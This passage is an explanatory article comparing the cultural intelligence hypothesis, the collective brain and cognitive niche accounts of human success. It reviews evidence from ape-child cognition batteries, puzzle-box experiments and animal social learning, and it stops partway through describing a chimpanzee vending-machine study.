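# The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain: how far inherited know-how explains human success

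## What do the cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain account claim?

The cultural intelligence hypothesis and the collective brain account are linked theories of why humans, alone among the apes, came to live in almost every habitat on land. Both attribute human success mainly to what people learn from one another, and give individual intelligence a smaller role than people usually assume. They belong to the study of cultural evolution, which is how skills and beliefs change as people pass them on.

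Both theories start from a puzzle about the brain. Over the last few million years, the brain of the human lineage tripled in size, and it is now about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's (Muthukrishna and Henrich 2016, *Innovation in the collective brain*). Brain tissue burns a lot of energy, large heads make birth dangerous, and a large brain takes years to mature, so its benefits must outweigh these disadvantages. Yet the brain does not seem especially good at working out from scratch how to live somewhere new. A person alone in unfamiliar country usually does badly, and well-equipped European expeditions have starved in places where local people had been raising children for centuries.

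Most of the argument depends on two concepts, social learning and cumulative culture. Social learning is learning that depends on observing another individual, being taught by them, or using what others have made. Cumulative culture is the stock of socially learned skills and knowledge that improve over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. For example, a child who picks up how to bake bread in an afternoon by watching a parent is learning socially. The bread also depends on cumulative culture, because different people worked out how to domesticate wheat, mill it, leaven dough and build ovens over thousands of years, and hardly anyone who can bake could have worked out all of this alone.

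### Two claims, one about minds and one about networks

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed in 2007, is about the individual mind. According to the hypothesis, humans differ from other apes chiefly in early-developing skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding what they are trying to do. Much of the rest of human thinking develops later, as children use those skills to learn what their group already knows.

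In *Human Culture in Evolutionary Perspective*, Tomasello argues that human cultural transmission differs from that of chimpanzees because it is cooperative. A chimpanzee that watches another use a tool gathers useful information much as it might from the inanimate world, and the animal it watches may not even notice. Human adults teach, and children conform to the local way of doing things as well as learning it. Teaching and conformity keep a practice stable so that the next improvement can build on the last, a process Tomasello calls a ratchet. He thinks this cooperation depends on "shared intentionality", the ability and the wish to form joint goals and attend to things together.

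Supporters of cultural explanations disagree about whether humans' distinctive mental capacities or their culture came first. Tomasello argues that shared intentionality makes human culture possible. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes something closer to the reverse order. Most of the supposedly unique capacities exist in weaker form in other species, it argues, and humans have more of them because a foraging life that depended on inherited skill selected for efficient transmission. Both views could be partly right if the capacities and culture coevolved, and Tomasello also thinks they developed together.

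The collective brain account is about populations. Muthukrishna and Henrich compare a society to a brain, with people as the neurons. On this view, inventions arise from a network of people who copy, vary and combine ideas, just as thoughts arise from many neurons rather than a single one. New ideas come from luck, small improvements and the recombination of existing parts. How fast they come depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are, transmission fidelity (how closely a learner's skill matches that of the demonstrator, the person they copy) and transmission variance (how widely learners differ after copying the same demonstrator). Variance is useful because a few learners, by experiment or by mistake, end up better than their demonstrator, and others can then copy them. Henrich had already modelled the effect of population size mathematically in 2004. In *What Makes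 Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that the same person will therefore look more creative in a larger network.

Either of these two claims could be true without the other, though they are easily confused. If toddlers had no special gift for social learning and were simply better than apes at everything, the cultural intelligence hypothesis would be false. Tools could still improve faster in large, well-connected populations, because people there would have more good ideas to copy. If toddlers did have the special gift, but nearly all inventions came from a few exceptional people whose output had little to do with whom they knew, the cultural intelligence hypothesis would be true and the collective brain account false.

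The two ideas also have different origins. The cultural intelligence hypothesis goes back to Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who held in the 1920s and 1930s that a child's higher thinking begins in exchanges with other people and only later becomes private. Henrike Moll and Tomasello acknowledged his influence in 2007 when they wrote of a "Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis". The collective brain account goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who from the 1980s treated culture as a second system of inheritance beside the genes and wrote mathematical models of how the two interact. In 1996 they asked why culture is common among animals but cumulative culture is rare. They argued that the first individuals able to learn by careful observation gain very little from it, because nobody around them yet knows anything worth the trouble of copying.

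### How knowledge could enlarge the brain

Neither claim explains the size of the brain. A third idea, the cultural brain hypothesis, proposes that natural selection enlarged brains in many species for their capacity to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal learns it alone or from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) turned this hypothesis into a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*.

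On this account, a large brain is a burden unless it holds useful knowledge. Animals that know more survive better, and their group can grow because they get more food from the same land. In a larger group with more knowledge, copying others becomes more useful than finding things out alone. Copying works best for animals that can pick a good demonstrator from outside the family and have a long youth in which to learn, so selection favours both traits. Once the group's knowledge exceeds what the average brain can hold, a larger brain becomes an advantage again, and it stores more for the next generation to copy.

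In the simulation, 50 groups of 10 individuals live, learn, migrate and die for 200,000 generations, which at human generation lengths is roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Each individual has a brain of size $b$ and an amount of knowledge $a$, which can never exceed $b$. The risk of dying before reproducing is

$$d = \frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\,e^{-\lambda a/b}$$

where $\lambda$ stands for how much survival a given amount of knowledge buys, or loosely how rich the environment is. An individual with $b = 50$ and an empty head dies young with probability 0.25. Fill the same brain completely and set $\lambda = 2$, the top of the range the researchers tried, and the risk drops to about 0.03.

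On average, a lone learner acquires a fixed fraction of the knowledge its brain could hold, while a copier acquires its demonstrator's knowledge multiplied by the transmission fidelity. Both amounts vary randomly, so a copier sometimes ends up knowing more than its demonstrator. Brain size, the tendency to copy, the tendency to copy non-parents and skill at choosing whom to copy are all heritable and evolve.

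Most runs of the model end with species whose members learn mainly on their own. A few produce cumulative culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues use that term only when an individual of average brain size would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. Four conditions make cumulative culture more likely.

- Transmission fidelity has to be very high. If the ancestors already copy a lot, take-off happens under a wide range of settings once fidelity passes 0.85. If they start as lone learners, which is more realistic, it has to be close to 1. The reason is easy to see, since at 0.85 copying alone would lose almost half of a body of knowledge in four generations, and lucky improvements have to outrun that loss.
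- Reproduction has to be fairly even. When the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the offspring, the population quickly becomes uniform, made up of large-brained lone learners, and often dies out. With no reproductive advantage for knowledge at all, take-off is also less likely.
- The environment has to reward knowledge well enough to pay for the brains.
- The ancestors have to be good individual learners. If they are poor ones, there is little to copy and brains stay smaller. If they are too good, copying never gets established unless fidelity is extremely high.

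That last condition matters for the whole dispute. Social learners in the simulation at first depend on what clever individuals have discovered, and where there is little knowledge to copy, lone learners displace them. So this theory, the most developed version of the cultural case, still requires a fair amount of individual intelligence early on, perhaps of the sort seen in chimpanzees, with culture driving the growth from there.

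The simulation shows that the argument is internally consistent, which is useful for an account with this many feedback loops, but it is weaker as evidence that things happened this way. The researchers chose the settings for fidelity and reproductive evenness, although in reality both would evolve. Knowledge is a single quantity in the simulation, so ideas cannot recombine. The comparison with real animals is also rough. Brain size and group size correlate at 0.72 among the simulated species that rely mainly on social learning and at 0.42 among those that do not, against 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. But that primate correlation was already known, and it was the original support for a competing idea, the social brain hypothesis, in which brains grew to keep track of allies and rivals. The cultural version offers an explanation for why the correlation is missing in carnivores and hoofed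 animals, which learn less from one another, but the simulation still produces a correlation of 0.42 in species that do not rely mainly on social learning.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises a more basic objection. Living in groups has serious disadvantages for primates, and it is hard to see why they would accept these, and those of a large brain, just to exchange information. The simulation partly answers this, because its groups grow when knowledge lets them feed more members, not because individuals join them to learn. But it has no separate term for the disadvantages of group life, which are the basis of the objection.

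### The case for individual intelligence

The simplest rival is the general intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans are better than other apes at all kinds of thinking, both physical and social. On this view, social learning is one more thing that a good brain does well, and human culture is the result of very clever apes living together. Larger brains do seem to help with many kinds of task. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a comparison of 36 species in which those with larger brains tended to do better at tasks that didn't involve copying, such as reaching around a transparent barrier for food. They also cite Reader, Hager and Laland's *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), which argues that primates have a general intelligence that tracks brain volume and may have been a precursor of cultural intelligence.

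A richer rival account is the "cognitive niche". John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the term, and Pinker (2010) develops the idea in *The cognitive niche*. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and most organisms evolve defences against being eaten: prey evolve speed and armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, all over many generations. Humans broke out of this arms race by reasoning about cause and effect. They can devise a trap or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, while prey and plants can respond only by evolving. Reasoning, cooperation and language each make the other two more valuable. For example, know-how is worth more to someone who can trade it, and language is worth more to someone with know-how to report.

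Pinker's example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. After the hunters had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it while the others listened at the surface for the knot. They marked the spot, using the vine's length and direction as a guide, then dug there and found the armadillo at once. Pinker says that some of this skill came down from earlier generations and some was improvised on the spot. He gives culture a substantial role, but in his account reasoning and language come first, and culture spreads and stores what they produce.

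Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. They object to the role that the cognitive niche account gives culture, in which learning from others is valuable because it saves effort. They argue that this saving alone does not make a population better off. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful behaviour is worth 10 and that the effort of discovering it takes away 3, so someone who learns alone nets 7. An imitator avoids that effort and nets 10 if the person they copy is up to date, so imitators spread. As they do, more of them copy other imitators, in a chain that leads back to someone who learned before conditions changed or in a different place. When copying gives the right answer only seven times in ten, imitators also net 7 on average and stop spreading. The population is then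 no better off than when everyone learned alone.

Social learning must therefore do more than save effort, and Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it could. People can rely on their own observation when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. They can start with a decent bow, adjust it, which is far easier than designing one, and pass the improved bow on. Or they can copy whoever seems most successful, taking the shape of the bow from one person and the sinew backing from another, and end up with a better bow without anyone understanding why it works better.

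This is a good argument against the claim that copying helps simply by saving the effort of learning for oneself, but it is weaker against the cognitive niche account as a whole. Clark Barrett and colleagues, who defend that account, had already described a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge", and in the first two of the three escape routes somebody still has to learn from the world directly. One of Boyd and colleagues' cases can be read either way. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak enough to fire a gun from it. He trailed a line, which failed, and then a half-submerged plate modelled on European rudders, which worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made poor versions, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that the hidden ones worked. The final step was an accident, but Reimer's experiments look very much like reasoning about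 a problem.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether people understand the techniques they depend on. According to the cognitive niche account, some people work out why a technique succeeds and pass on that understanding with it. Boyd and colleagues expect that people often use techniques without being able to see why they work, which is called causal opacity.

### A version for other species

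The name "cultural intelligence hypothesis" has a second meaning. Whiten and van Schaik, in *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007), first used it for the idea that culture may have driven brain growth in great apes other than humans. Van Schaik and Burkart, in *Social learning and evolution* (2011), extended the idea to animals generally. On this view, an animal with more chances to learn from others should acquire more skills during its lifetime. Species with more such chances should also evolve greater general intelligence, because selection for social learning also improves the ability to learn alone.

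Herrmann and colleagues expect a specialised human advantage, strongest in social skills. Van Schaik and Burkart expect almost the opposite, that social life sharpens solitary problem-solving too. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested the evolutionary part of the hypothesis by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in zoos, where both live under similar conditions. The Sumatran orang-utans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better and explored more cautiously. This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because it is a single comparison between two species that may differ in other ways.

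### What each view predicts

| View | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural intelligence hypothesis (Herrmann and colleagues) | Before school age, children do about as well as apes on physical problems and much better on social ones | An equal lead on both kinds of problem |
| General intelligence hypothesis | Children lead on physical and social problems alike | A lead confined to social problems |
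| Collective brain | Larger and better-connected populations invent more and keep more complex tools, even if their members are no cleverer | Invention that depends on talented individuals wherever they live |
| Cognitive niche | Some users of a technique can explain why it works, and clever newcomers can work out how to live in a strange place | Vital techniques that nobody can explain, and newcomers who fail until locals teach them |
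| Cultural brain hypothesis | Across species, brain size goes with group size most strongly where social learning is common | An equally strong link in species that learn alone |
| Van Schaik and Burkart's version | Animals with more chances to learn from others are also better at solving problems alone | Sociable species that copy well but are no better alone |

Some evidence fits both accounts. Pinker cites data from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan in which men in foraging societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Pinker interprets this as the apprenticeship of a species that relies on its intelligence. One would also expect a long apprenticeship in a species that relies on inherited know-how, which takes years to learn.

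## Are young children cleverer than apes, or better at learning from others?

Adults have spent decades absorbing language, arithmetic and techniques that other people worked out, and nobody can separate the effects of this learning from the rest of what adults can do. Psychologists who want to know what abilities humans start with therefore test toddlers. The general intelligence hypothesis predicts that toddlers will do better than apes on every kind of problem, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they will at first do better only on social ones.

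Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and averaged 10 years old, while the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged 6. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant worked alone with a human experimenter for three to five hours in total over several days.

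Ten of the 16 tasks are about the physical world, on scales for space, quantities and causality. The other six are social, on scales for social learning, communication and theory of mind (working out what others see, want or intend). In most tasks, the participant has to find a hidden reward. In the transposition task, the experimenter hides a reward under a cup and then moves the cups around in full view. In the noise task, she shakes a container, and a rattle reveals the reward. In one of the intentions tasks, she tries and fails to open a container, which helps participants find the reward if they understand what she is trying to do. In the social learning task, the experimenter instead solves a small puzzle whose solution isn't obvious, for example by shaking a reward out of a tube, and then lets the participant try.

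On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 0.68 correct, and the orangutans 0.59. On the social tasks the children averaged 0.74, the chimpanzees 0.36 and the orangutans 0.33. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis and give no support to the general intelligence hypothesis. The scores on individual tasks fit this pattern less consistently than the averages do.

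| Scale | Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remembering where a reward is | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Space | Object permanence: following a reward that moves out of sight | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Space | Rotation: following a reward as its surroundings turn | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Space | Transposition: following a reward as containers change places | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
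| Quantities | Picking the larger amount | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Quantities | Picking the larger amount after an addition | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Causality | Noise: using a rattle to find a reward | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Causality | Shape: using a visible change that a hidden reward makes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Causality | Tool use: raking in a reward with a stick | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Causality | Tool properties: choosing a tool that works | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
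| Social learning | Copying a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | Comprehension: using a person's cues to find a reward | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Communication | Pointing to a reward for a person to fetch | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Communication | Attentional state: gesturing to suit where a person is looking | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Theory of mind | Following a person's gaze | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
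| Theory of mind | Intentions: inferring what a person is trying to do | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

### How much depends on two tasks

Two tasks with very lopsided results have a large effect on the averages. Each domain score is the mean of three scales, and the social learning scale is a single task with three trials. Without that scale, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20. The chimpanzees did far better on the tool-use task, which has only one trial. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, by 10 to 24 points. Without the tool-use task, the children would lead by about 16 points on causality and about 5 on the physical domain as a whole.

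The contrast therefore shrinks from 38 points against none to 20 against 5. It still runs in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is much less striking. The social learning task is worth keeping because copying is the skill in dispute, but three trials are few for a task that accounts for half of a famous result.

Guessing also makes the two domains hard to compare. A participant can score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but on only two of the six social ones. Suppose one animal knows the answer on 40% of trials and another on 20%, and both guess between two cups the rest of the time. They score 70% and 60%, so guessing halves the gap. Guessing can't turn a large lead into a tie, but it makes modest physical leads harder to see, while social scores can fall close to zero.

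Another explanation that Herrmann and colleagues offer for their results is that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case. The children did better on the social tasks and on the causality tasks that required a judgement before acting. Both may depend on grasping something unseen, such as the reward that makes a container rattle or the intention that makes a hand reach. But the researchers say this understanding could still have evolved for reading minds and later spread to objects.

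The table supports this alternative more than they allow. The children led the chimpanzees by 24 points on the noise task. They led by 21 to 26 points on four of the six social tasks and did not lead on pointing. Their lead was far larger only on the copying task, where it was 76 points. One could fairly describe the results as a moderate advantage on many problems where something is hidden, and a much larger advantage in learning from a demonstration.

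### What happens as children and apes grow

The chimpanzees that matched toddlers on physical problems were mostly much older. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) removed this age gap by testing 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all roughly 2 to 4 years old, on nine social and five physical tasks. At 2, the children scored higher on average on the social tasks, but the difference on the physical tasks was not statistically significant. By 3 they scored higher on both, and by 4 their lead on the physical tasks was clear. The apes' scores barely changed over the same ages.

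The researchers also followed 44 young apes for three years. The apes typically didn't pass the tool-use task until age 7, while children passed it at 4. The chimpanzees in 2007 therefore probably far outperformed the children on tool use because of their age and experience. The young apes also took until 7 to pass a task that required inferring an experimenter's goal, and they never reliably passed the copying task, even at 8.

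The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that children will move ahead of apes in social skills first and physical skills afterwards. But the evidence for that order is weaker than the averages suggest. The youngest groups had only 16 children and 15 apes, too few to rule out a modest difference in physical skills. Wobber et al. also set a pass mark for each task. On that measure, the 2-year-old children passed three of the five physical tasks, while the 2-year-old apes passed four tasks, all of them social. Some of the pass marks were lenient (following a gaze once in ten trials was enough), so they are no better a guide than the averages, but they suggest that children were already ahead in physical skills at age 2.

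Children's later lead on physical tasks may come from learning from other people, or from a more powerful general intelligence that takes a few years to mature. Wobber et al. found that certain early social skills tended to come before success on other tasks, which fits the first explanation, but they accept that they could not separate the effects of social skill from those of language. They suggest studying children who lack spoken language, and animals such as dogs and meerkats that have no language but may be more cooperative than apes.

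### Is there such a thing as social intelligence?

Individual differences offer another way to test the two hypotheses. If the scores reflected one general ability, individuals who did well on one task should tend to do well on the others. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report in *The Gap is Social* that Herrmann's team looked for such a general factor in the 2007 data and did not find one. The children's scores grouped into separate spatial, physical and social abilities. The chimpanzees' scores formed only two groups, one spatial and one containing everything else. This supports the idea that young children have a distinct set of social skills.

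Newer work on apes makes it less clear what the social average measures. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) tested 48 apes of four species on six tasks, in ten sessions over a year and a half. Individual apes differed in stable ways. When the researchers added data from other tasks, apes that did well on one nonsocial task tended to do well on others. Scores on the social tasks did not correlate with scores on the nonsocial tasks or with each other. An ape's average over several social tasks may therefore not measure any single ability, though some of these tasks differed from those in the 2007 battery.

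Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to many other animals, including ten more primate species by the count in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos performed much like chimpanzees. Baboons and macaques scored about as well as apes, according to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These findings do not fit well with the idea that general ability rises with brain size. They also suggest that the battery may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between species. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that four species of parrot matched chimpanzees on the social tasks, although the parrots often scored no better than chance across the battery. If parrots that are largely guessing can match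 chimpanzees, the social tasks may be too hard or too unfamiliar for chimpanzees to show what they know.

### Upbringing and the human experimenter

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that experiments of this kind cannot reveal an evolved difference. They compare the experiments to the intelligence tests that American psychologists gave army recruits a century ago. Recent immigrants scored worse than people who had lived in the country for years, and one leading psychologist attributed this to inherited ability, although the obvious cause was familiarity with English and American customs.

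They argue that comparisons of apes and children repeat the mistake. The children grew up in homes where adults pointed at things and showed and handed them objects every day. Apes in institutions have much less of this experience, yet experimenters test them on human gestures. Human babies need about nine months to learn to follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. So an ape's failure after a few minutes of exposure doesn't show that it can't learn.

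Upbringing affects how well apes do on these tests. In one earlier experiment on pointing, children did better than the apes on average, but the two apes raised in a human environment did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Jamie Russell and colleagues, which compared apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings with apes that had grown up in rich communication with people. The second group did better, especially on communication, and scored close to the children in the 2007 study. Even Tomasello and Call (2008), who defend comparing captive apes with children, note that human-raised apes seem to have more cognitive skills than wild ones.

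Some of the criticism is too sweeping. Leavens and colleagues say that in all the studies they list, the apes were caged and the children were not, and they count this as an uncontrolled difference in the 2007 experiment. But the children there sat behind a Plexiglas window, as did some of the apes. Being orphaned does not seem to explain the apes' poor social scores. Wobber et al. compared 13 orphans with 13 apes raised by their mothers and found no significant difference on social tasks, although the mother-reared apes did better on physical tasks. This doesn't answer the main objection, because an ape mother does not point things out the way a human parent does.

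Human-raised chimpanzees provide a better check. Tomasello and Moll describe an experiment in which an adult played simple cooperative games with three of them and then suddenly stopped. None of the chimpanzees tried to get the adult to start again, whereas every 18- and 24-month-old child in a matching experiment tried at least once. Three animals is a very small sample, and their upbringing may still have differed a good deal from a child's. But a human upbringing evidently does not remove every difference. Leavens and colleagues themselves accept that apes raised with constant exposure to speech do not learn to speak.

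Leavens and colleagues' second, more philosophical objection is that nobody can observe an intention or a belief directly, so success on a task can't prove that the child understood anyone's mind. This is a problem for some descriptions of the theory of mind tasks. It matters less for the claim that children learn more from others, because anyone can see whether a child solves the puzzle after watching a demonstration.

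Another concern is that every tester was human, so the children watched a member of their own species and the apes did not. In a reply to the 2007 paper, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) wrote that apes do learn socially when the demonstrator is a familiar ape or a person they have bonded with, and that techniques had spread faithfully within and between groups of apes in such experiments. This objection applies directly to the copying task, where the chimpanzees scored 0.10.

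Herrmann and colleagues anticipated this worry and cited earlier work with the same social tasks, in which it made no significant difference whether the other party was human or ape. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were the shyest, and an ape's boldness did not predict its social score. But a bold ape may still pay little attention to a stranger's actions, and Wobber et al. mention an eye-tracking study in which chimpanzees followed a human's gaze less readily than a chimpanzee's. Dogs, bred to live with people, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This suggests that some of the social tasks measure attunement to humans in particular, whether it comes from genes or upbringing.

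The 2007 experiment therefore shows a large difference in what German toddlers and sanctuary apes had learned to do with a human partner. It is weaker evidence that evolution alone produced the difference. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, a child's skills develop through contact with people, so genes need not explain the whole difference. But the hypothesis does require that children gain more from this contact than apes would. A fair test would require apes raised fully as children are, which many researchers now consider unethical.

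### Solving a puzzle box in a group

Another experiment let each species learn from its own kind. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and 3- and 4-year-old children. The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial then opened the way to the best one. The animals got food and the children got stickers. Several individuals could watch or use the box at once, so a discovery could spread.

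Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each. Only one of the 33 animals reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

The children helped one another. They told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they had won. Those who received more of this help tended to get further with the box. The researchers saw nothing like it in the chimpanzees or the capuchins, which used the box mainly to get food for themselves.

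This experiment avoids the problem of human demonstrators, because the chimpanzees had familiar chimpanzees to watch. It also comes closer than the battery to testing the theory's central process, in which one step builds on another. But it doesn't remove the difference in upbringing, and children from modern homes have handled many more doors, buttons and dials than any ape. The link between help and success is also a correlation, and a bright child may have been better at both solving the box and attracting help. Some of the teaching was in words, so the children's advantage may come as much from language as from any more basic gift for social learning.

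### What children invent on their own

If young children owe most of their advantage to learning from others, they should do much worse when they have nobody to copy. Sarah Beck, Ian Apperly and colleagues tested this in *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011). They put a small bucket holding a sticker at the bottom of a tall tube and gave children a pipe cleaner, which they could bend into a hook to lift the bucket by its handle. A captive crow had solved a similar problem by bending a piece of wire.

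Children between 3 and 5 almost always failed to make a hook on their own, even when they had time to handle the materials beforehand. But when an adult showed them how, even the youngest made one easily. The hard part was thinking of making a hook. The children didn't simply lack knowledge of what hooks are for, because those from 4 to 7 picked a ready-made one when the researchers offered it.

Eva Reindl, Beck and colleagues found that children can do more when a problem is simpler. In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* (2016), they gave children aged 2 to 3½ 12 problems, each modelled on a way apes use tools. Without a demonstration, at least some of the children invented the right kind of tool use for 11 of the problems. More of the children discovered the behaviours that are more common among wild apes.

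These results seem at odds with the 0.23 that toddlers scored on tool use in 2007, but that score came from a single trial with one kind of tool. Reindl and colleagues concluded that children and apes have a similar ability to invent simple tool use. Every problem in their experiment was based on something apes already do, so it could show that children match apes but not whether they surpass them. The hook experiment is more informative on that point. Young children made little progress on it alone but learned quickly from a demonstration.

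Beck and colleagues also found that 8-year-olds made the hook about as well as adults. The change between 5 and 8 could come from a maturing brain, from several more years of seeing how people make things, or from both. A test at two and a half cannot separate these explanations, because the abilities in question have barely appeared by then. It can show which skills come early enough to help build the others, but it does not measure how well an adult can reason, and a species with a long childhood might well develop its general intelligence late. Tomasello and Moll take a much stronger view, that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would end up with a mind not very different from an ape's. The toddler experiments are compatible with that claim but come nowhere near establishing it.

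## Do other animals accumulate culture, and when did humans begin to?

Until recently, most researchers thought that only humans build on the know-how they inherit, so a chimpanzee alone on Tomasello and Moll's desert island would lose far less than a child would. In 2011, *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* stated as background that many species have local traditions, from chimpanzee tool use to birdsong dialects, but that only humans seemed able to accumulate improvements to them.

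Some animals gradually improve on what they learn from others, which is half of what cumulative culture requires. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons flew home from an unfamiliar place while researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. These pairs found efficient routes sooner than fixed pairs or lone birds did. But one pigeon could in theory have found the final route by itself. The harder question is whether an animal can learn from others something it could not have invented.

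### Copying or reinventing

Claudio Tennie, who studies early prehistory at the University of Tübingen, proposed with colleagues in 2009 that apes can't accumulate culture. According to their hypothesis, ape culture lies largely or entirely within a "zone of latent solutions", the range of behaviour that any member of a species could work out alone, given the right circumstances and enough motivation. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues defend the idea against its critics in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (2020).

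On this view, living among chimpanzees that crack nuts still helps a young one learn to do it. It finds stones and nuts lying together, learns that nuts contain food and has a reason to keep trying. The group therefore affects how many of its members crack nuts, but each animal works out how to hammer them for itself.

Tennie and colleagues illustrate this with the party game in which players whisper a sentence down a line and it comes out garbled. In their variation, each player only taps the next one on the shoulder, and a helper behind each player whispers the original sentence. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, although no player has passed it on. Uniform behaviour within a group is therefore poor evidence of copying. Lack of change may even count against it, because copying errors should make a technique drift. Archaeologists have found 4,300-year-old chimpanzee nut-cracking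 stones that fit the technique chimpanzees use today. Tennie and colleagues accept that this isn't conclusive, since a technique may stay the same because it is hard to improve.

Better evidence comes from apes that reinvent a wild technique without having seen it. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, captive chimpanzees began scooping with sticks, much as some wild chimpanzees do to collect algae. Humans have a zone of latent solutions too, which would explain why toddlers can invent many of the ways apes use tools. Tennie and colleagues think that humans get beyond theirs by copying the technique itself, and that apes don't copy this way.

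It is hard to settle whether primates can invent nut-cracking alone or must learn it from others. Several captive groups have apparently invented it, but when Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees nuts and stones for more than a year, none of them cracked any nuts. Critics replied that those chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Even if the chimpanzees could not invent nut-cracking, the experiment could not show that they would have learned it from a demonstrator. A good test has to show that animals fail alone but succeed after watching a demonstrator. Researchers published two such tests on the same day in March 2024.

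### A box that no bee opened alone

Bridges and colleagues' puzzle box held sugar solution under a clear lid. To reach it, a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Some bees had solved an earlier, one-step version unaided (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*). None solved the two-step version unaided, although two colonies had closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days and another had them for 72 hours over 24 days. Both periods were longer than the average bumblebee's foraging life of about eight days.

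The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators in sessions of up to 20 minutes. After 30 to 40 sessions, five of the 15 could open the box alone, though they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

But no bee invented the solution. The demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, and their training took about two days. Two bees that had learned by watching later became demonstrators, but the experimenters trained them first, so the skill never passed along a chain of bees without human help. The bees did not build on the skill either, and wild bees would have little chance to, because bumblebee colonies in temperate regions die out each year and leave only inexperienced queens.

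It is also unclear how complex the learned behaviour was. All five successful observers had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. Observers often followed right behind the demonstrator, so they may have made the squeezing movement themselves and connected it with the sugar that came next. Lone bees may have failed because the reward came too late for them to connect it with the blue tab, which is a narrower problem than the task being too complex. Even so, a third of the observers learned from another bee how to open the box, which three colonies had failed to work out on their own.

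### A vending machine for chimpanzees

The chimpanzee experiment bears more directly on Tennie's argument. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a forested sanctuary in Zambia. Each group had a machine that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer against a spring, held it open and put the ball into a hole in the drawer. About 75 balls lay nearby.

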